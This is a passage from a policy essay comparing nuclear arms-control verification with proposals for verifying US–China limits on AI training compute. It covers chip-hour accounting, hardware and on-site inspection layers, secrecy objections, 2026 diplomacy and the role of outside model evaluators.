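Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At half their peak speed, the chips would need about 281,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of the month's total, to perform 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors could account for 97 per cent of the month's chip-hours, they could rule out a run of that size in that month. Over two months, however, the unchecked 3 per cent would add up to more than enough for such a run. At a site as large as Abilene, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.96 per cent of the chip-hours in a single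 month. The method therefore suits small sites or high limits, unless inspectors can check nearly everything.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem differently. The first author is the Mauricio Baker who reviewed the record of nuclear inspections. They separate declared uses of compute, where inspectors check that an account is true, from undeclared uses, where the task is to find what a government has left out. They cover only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and propose six "layers" of verification:

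1. Security features built into the chips
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure things such as power use
4. Protected channels for whistleblowers
5. Interviews with staff
6. Each government's own intelligence work

Baker and colleagues hope that each of the six layers could eventually verify compliance by itself, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Satellite images only supplement these layers, which is almost the reverse of SALT, where satellites provided most of the verification.

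The first three layers could let a machine examine secret information and report only whether it matched the declaration, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until there is much more research. The other three are available sooner, but they depend on people. A government could staff a classified project with a few carefully chosen people, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing works less well when those who know about a violation are few and loyal. The layers may also be less independent than they look, since a security service that controlled a site could both tamper with the sensors and coach the staff.

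Both proposals need more access than INF or START inspectors had, because they would put inspectors, or devices the inspectors trust, next to the machines doing the secret work. Governments might not accept this even if it would work.

### The rule from 1972 in a treaty on AI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes its rule on national technical means from the ABM Treaty, including the bans on interference and deliberate concealment and the reference to international law. Under this rule, for example, China could not lawfully blind an American satellite used to count cooling towers, and Chinese satellites would have the same protection from the United States.

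The draft leaves out the 1972 exemption for existing building practices. Without it, the parties would have to decide when normal secrecy became deliberate concealment, because data centres have roofs and operators encrypt their traffic for ordinary security reasons. SALT II never settled this question for encrypted telemetry.

The old reference to international law is also vaguer when applied to AI. Satellites observe from space, but the most useful intelligence about a training run might come from breaking into the computers, and the operator of a classified project could hardly give a hacker the protections an inspector would have.

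Scher and colleagues want continuous checks on how chips are used at declared sites, in addition to outside observation. If the checks are not good enough, the operator has to switch the chips off. Inspectors then confirm that they stay off, which is easier than verifying what running chips are doing. Sensitive sites, including those of armies and intelligence agencies, could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The draft's commentary acknowledges that some countries might see this as unfair.

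The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year of undeclared sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council that governs the treaty has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory unless the accused member loses its vote. The Soviet Union wanted the same veto over inspections in the test ban talks of the 1950s.

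The protection for secrets is also uncertain. Inspectors are supposed to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and governments would not get access to models they had not trained. But another clause requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Read literally, this would send any secret that reached the body, including a model's detailed test results, to the rival most likely to exploit it.

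## Whether governments running classified AI projects would accept inspectors

Foreign inspectors checking the work inside an AI data centre would get closer to a government's secrets than the INF or START teams did. Mauricio Baker nevertheless argued in 2023 that nuclear history gives grounds for "qualified optimism" about verifying agreements on AI. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, considered only rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. The chips would contain monitoring mechanisms, such as an activity log that nobody could alter without leaving traces.

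Baker listed the objections that governments had raised to nuclear inspections and asked whether AI would make any of them worse. Baker considered an objection manageable if states had adopted a nuclear verification system despite an objection at least as serious, and the system had worked.

Baker argues that states have accepted similar risks to their secrets before. An AI agreement would require governments to disclose where their chips are, but nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy plants are, and Washington and Moscow gave each other the locations of their missile bases. Inspectors would also have to work near secret equipment, and states have let IAEA inspectors and cameras operate close to sensitive designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking inspection data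 since 1970. However, the agency was judging itself, and the CIA's use of United Nations inspections in Iraq shows that an international body can leak in other ways.

Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than what states already accept for nuclear plants. Law and habit would also be obstacles, but Baker expected them to weaken with experience. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then expanded to all declared plants in the 1960s and to undeclared ones after the discovery of Iraq's programme. According to an IAEA history, governments in the early years would have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

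The argument's weakness is that its reassuring examples come from different systems. The evidence on cost comes from the IAEA, which mostly inspects civilian plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The evidence on military secrets comes from the American and Soviet treaties, whose inspectors stayed out of the laboratories where each side designed its warheads. No nuclear system had to overcome all the objections at once. Baker acknowledges that his optimism also depends on somebody first inventing a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. That may be the hardest part of the problem. Baker also thought that governments would probably tolerate only less costly verification for AI, because it was a fairly low priority for them in 2023.

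### Weak systems before strong ones

Inspections from Stockholm to START followed the order Baker describes. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let four inspectors at a time look at troops in open country. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors into missile bases, and START allowed them to count the warheads on long-range missiles.

The dates suggest that experience with inspections mattered less than this order implies. Gorbachev told Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986 that he would accept whatever verification was needed, but the Stockholm rules did not take effect until January 1987, so inspections under them could not have reassured him. By December 1987 Moscow had agreed in principle to suspect-site inspections under START, seven months before the first American team reached Rechitsa. Gorbachev approved all three agreements, and his change of mind explains their quick succession better than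 experience does.

Experience probably helped more with the details. By the time Bush and Gorbachev signed START, Americans had been watching the gate at Votkinsk for three years, and the two governments had settled their dispute over the X-ray machine 16 months earlier.

Weak verification systems can also stay weak for a long time. SALT's combination of satellites and a complaints commission lasted 15 years before the INF Treaty added inspectors, and the biological weapons treaty of 1972 still has none. The IAEA improved faster, but only after a war had exposed its failure in Iraq. Baker found that changes the agency could make by majority vote, such as using new equipment, spread much sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify. This is a good reason to design a first AI agreement so that its verification can be strengthened without a new treaty.

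The INF Treaty was signed 41 years after Baruch's proposal. That would be far too long for AI, where a limit on training compute could become outdated within a few years. But most of the delay was political. American inspectors were inside a Soviet missile base within 22 months of Moscow accepting the principle of on-site inspection at Stockholm. Sandia's early work on monitoring factory gates also shows that engineers can start developing verification tools before there is a treaty.

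Daley draws a similar lesson from the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing monitoring methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley proposes much shorter rounds of joint testing, which could begin as unofficial exercises. These tests would save time only if political leaders later wanted an agreement. The treaty has still not come into force, although its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

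### How doubts feed one another

Daley is less hopeful than Baker, and uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to explain why. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing without restricting what either could train. Daley considers this weaker than a limit but still useful. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare these with lists of chips.

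Suppose China reports how much work each site does every week. American analysts combine the figures with satellite pictures and job advertisements, and work out when a laboratory starts its most important training runs. Chinese security officials notice and insist on yearly totals instead. The Americans can no longer rule out a secret run in the spring, and a senator who never liked the agreement demands the logs of every chip. Those logs would reveal even more than the weekly figures, so the Chinese officials become more determined to refuse.

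In Daley's account, AI speeds up this cycle. Better software for finding violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. A government deciding what to hand over has to consider what a rival's future systems could learn from records stored today.

The nuclear record offers some support for this argument. Opponents of a test ban cited the real but uncertain possibility that explosions could be muffled in caverns when they demanded more proof. To limit such disputes, Daley suggests that a trusted panel should test claims about cheating under agreed assumptions, and that independent teams should repeat the work.

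But in August 1987, fear of espionage led Washington to ask for less proof of compliance, and the INF Treaty went ahead. Kennedy also reduced his demand from 20 inspections to seven because he wanted a test ban. Leaders who want an agreement can settle for less certainty, so Daley's cycle most endangers an agreement when leaders are half-hearted about it and their opponents are determined.

### Overruling the secrecy agencies

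Gorbachev accepted the Stockholm inspections against the wishes of the KGB and the General Staff. A year later, Reagan sided with U.S. intelligence agencies when they objected to Soviet visits. A leader who wanted inspectors in a classified AI project would face at least as much resistance, and U.S. security agencies have recently become more involved in AI.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The order also created classified benchmarks for the models, according to Mullick's *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (2026). The scheme is formally voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates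 Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a president who wanted to admit Chinese inspectors would have to change it first.

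Some legal barriers would be harder for a president to remove. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that this rule may well apply to AI models. A foreign inspector testing a model that could produce such information might therefore be receiving nuclear secrets.

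Classifying AI research in general would be harder. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that it would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow. They think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that Congress would have to authorize any restrictions on research. None of this would prevent the government from keeping research in its own projects secret.

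Much less is public about China. Its missile bases are closed to inspectors, but it allows international inspections of some civilian nuclear and chemical plants. Xi Jinping has more power than an American president to overrule his security services, and no legislature could block him. It is unclear whether he would want to overrule them, and there is no public sign that anyone has asked him to decide.

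### Proof without the secrets

INF inspectors could check a missile's neutron emissions without seeing its warhead because the two governments had agreed on what the reading should be. Daley wants a whole system of AI monitoring to have the same property, called "filterability", so that the inspected country could check what the monitoring devices had collected, what the inspectors had kept and who had received it. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a government trying to defeat it.

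The two countries' chip industries are also becoming more separate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China built up its own production. The Commerce Department had just tightened its rules again, including those on Chinese firms renting chips in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

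Monitoring built into chips would therefore have to work on at least two families of hardware, and each government would suspect hidden functions in the other's. During the INF inspections, escorts could examine a measuring tape or a camera at the airport. To examine a chip as thoroughly, Chinese engineers would need design details that Washington is unlikely to give them while it restricts sales of the chips themselves.

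American and Chinese engineers could work on verification measures before their governments agree on any limits. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare such measures. The two governments' announcements about those talks do not mention this work.

### A reason to want limits

Nuclear rivals accepted parity partly because neither could expect to escape retaliation. In AI, as Daley points out, a country that believes its lead could become permanent has little reason to warn its rival of what it is building.

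A simple calculation with invented values shows the difference. Suppose a government values the even outcome of an agreement at 50, and racing subtracts 10 from whatever it ends up with. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, the government will prefer to race whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. Two overconfident governments could then both refuse a deal, although at least one of them would be wrong about its chances. If a lead soon fades, so that the winner ends up with 60 and the loser with 40, even a government certain of winning gets only 50 after the subtraction, which is no better than the agreement.

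Bessent's remarks suggest Washington thinks its lead is valuable. He called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and said he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind in chips. He did not say the lead would be decisive. By Daley's reasoning, China might welcome warning of American advances if it is behind. But it might also fear that inspectors would discover how far behind it is, as Khrushchev did when he had few missiles.

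After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

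Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This limit on how they use AI would be very hard to verify. A satellite cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, and an inspector reading the records would have to trust that nobody had added the approval afterwards. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

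Both governments seem to want to avoid an accident or an unintended war, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on its own most advanced AI that foreign inspectors would have to verify.

### Practice at lower stakes

The U.S. and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements about the dialogue, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical, and both describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises (ABC News,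 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

This gives neither country access to the other's data centres, and it is a smaller step than Stockholm. But the channel could help with verification. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow later carried the notices that INF inspectors relied on, and an AI channel could carry declarations of chips or training runs if the two governments agreed to make them.

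Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
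- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham is prioritising an international agreement over a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

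The proposed checks apply to developers, and the announcement does not mention one government inspecting another's classified work, so a country could probably sign the compact and keep its military projects closed. Even so, checks on companies might make later inspections easier to accept. Baker reports that during negotiations on nuclear inspections, the nuclear powers volunteered their commercial plants for inspection, which eased other countries' fears of an unfair commercial disadvantage. The United States and China could likewise begin with company data centres.

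### Evaluators whom companies invite

Some AI companies already let outsiders test their models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Apollo Research, a safety research group, have both examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Britain wants more of this. Burnham has offered companies the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

Such tests show that a company will let outsiders examine a model when it considers the risk to its secrets acceptable. They could also teach evaluators what access they need, and governments would want to know this when designing inspections.

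But these companies can choose their evaluators, and METR and Apollo Research do not build competing models, whereas INF inspectors worked for the government most likely to fight the country they were visiting. A closer commercial equivalent would be Anthropic giving OpenAI's engineers free access to its offices and the right to report back to their employer.

Governments would also disagree over what an inspection report could leave out. The host of an INF inspection could add comments to the team's report but could not remove the inspectors' findings. If China could black out parts of a report on its data centre, American officials would suspect that the missing lines described a violation. But an unredacted report might reveal the secrets that the project was classified to protect.

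Governments can also force companies to accept inspections. Bank examiners work for regulators who can compel a bank to show its records, and an American law could give AI evaluators the same power over Anthropic or OpenAI. The US government could even grant METR's staff security clearances and send them into a classified American project. But it would not clear a Chinese inspector, and no regulator could order it to do so.
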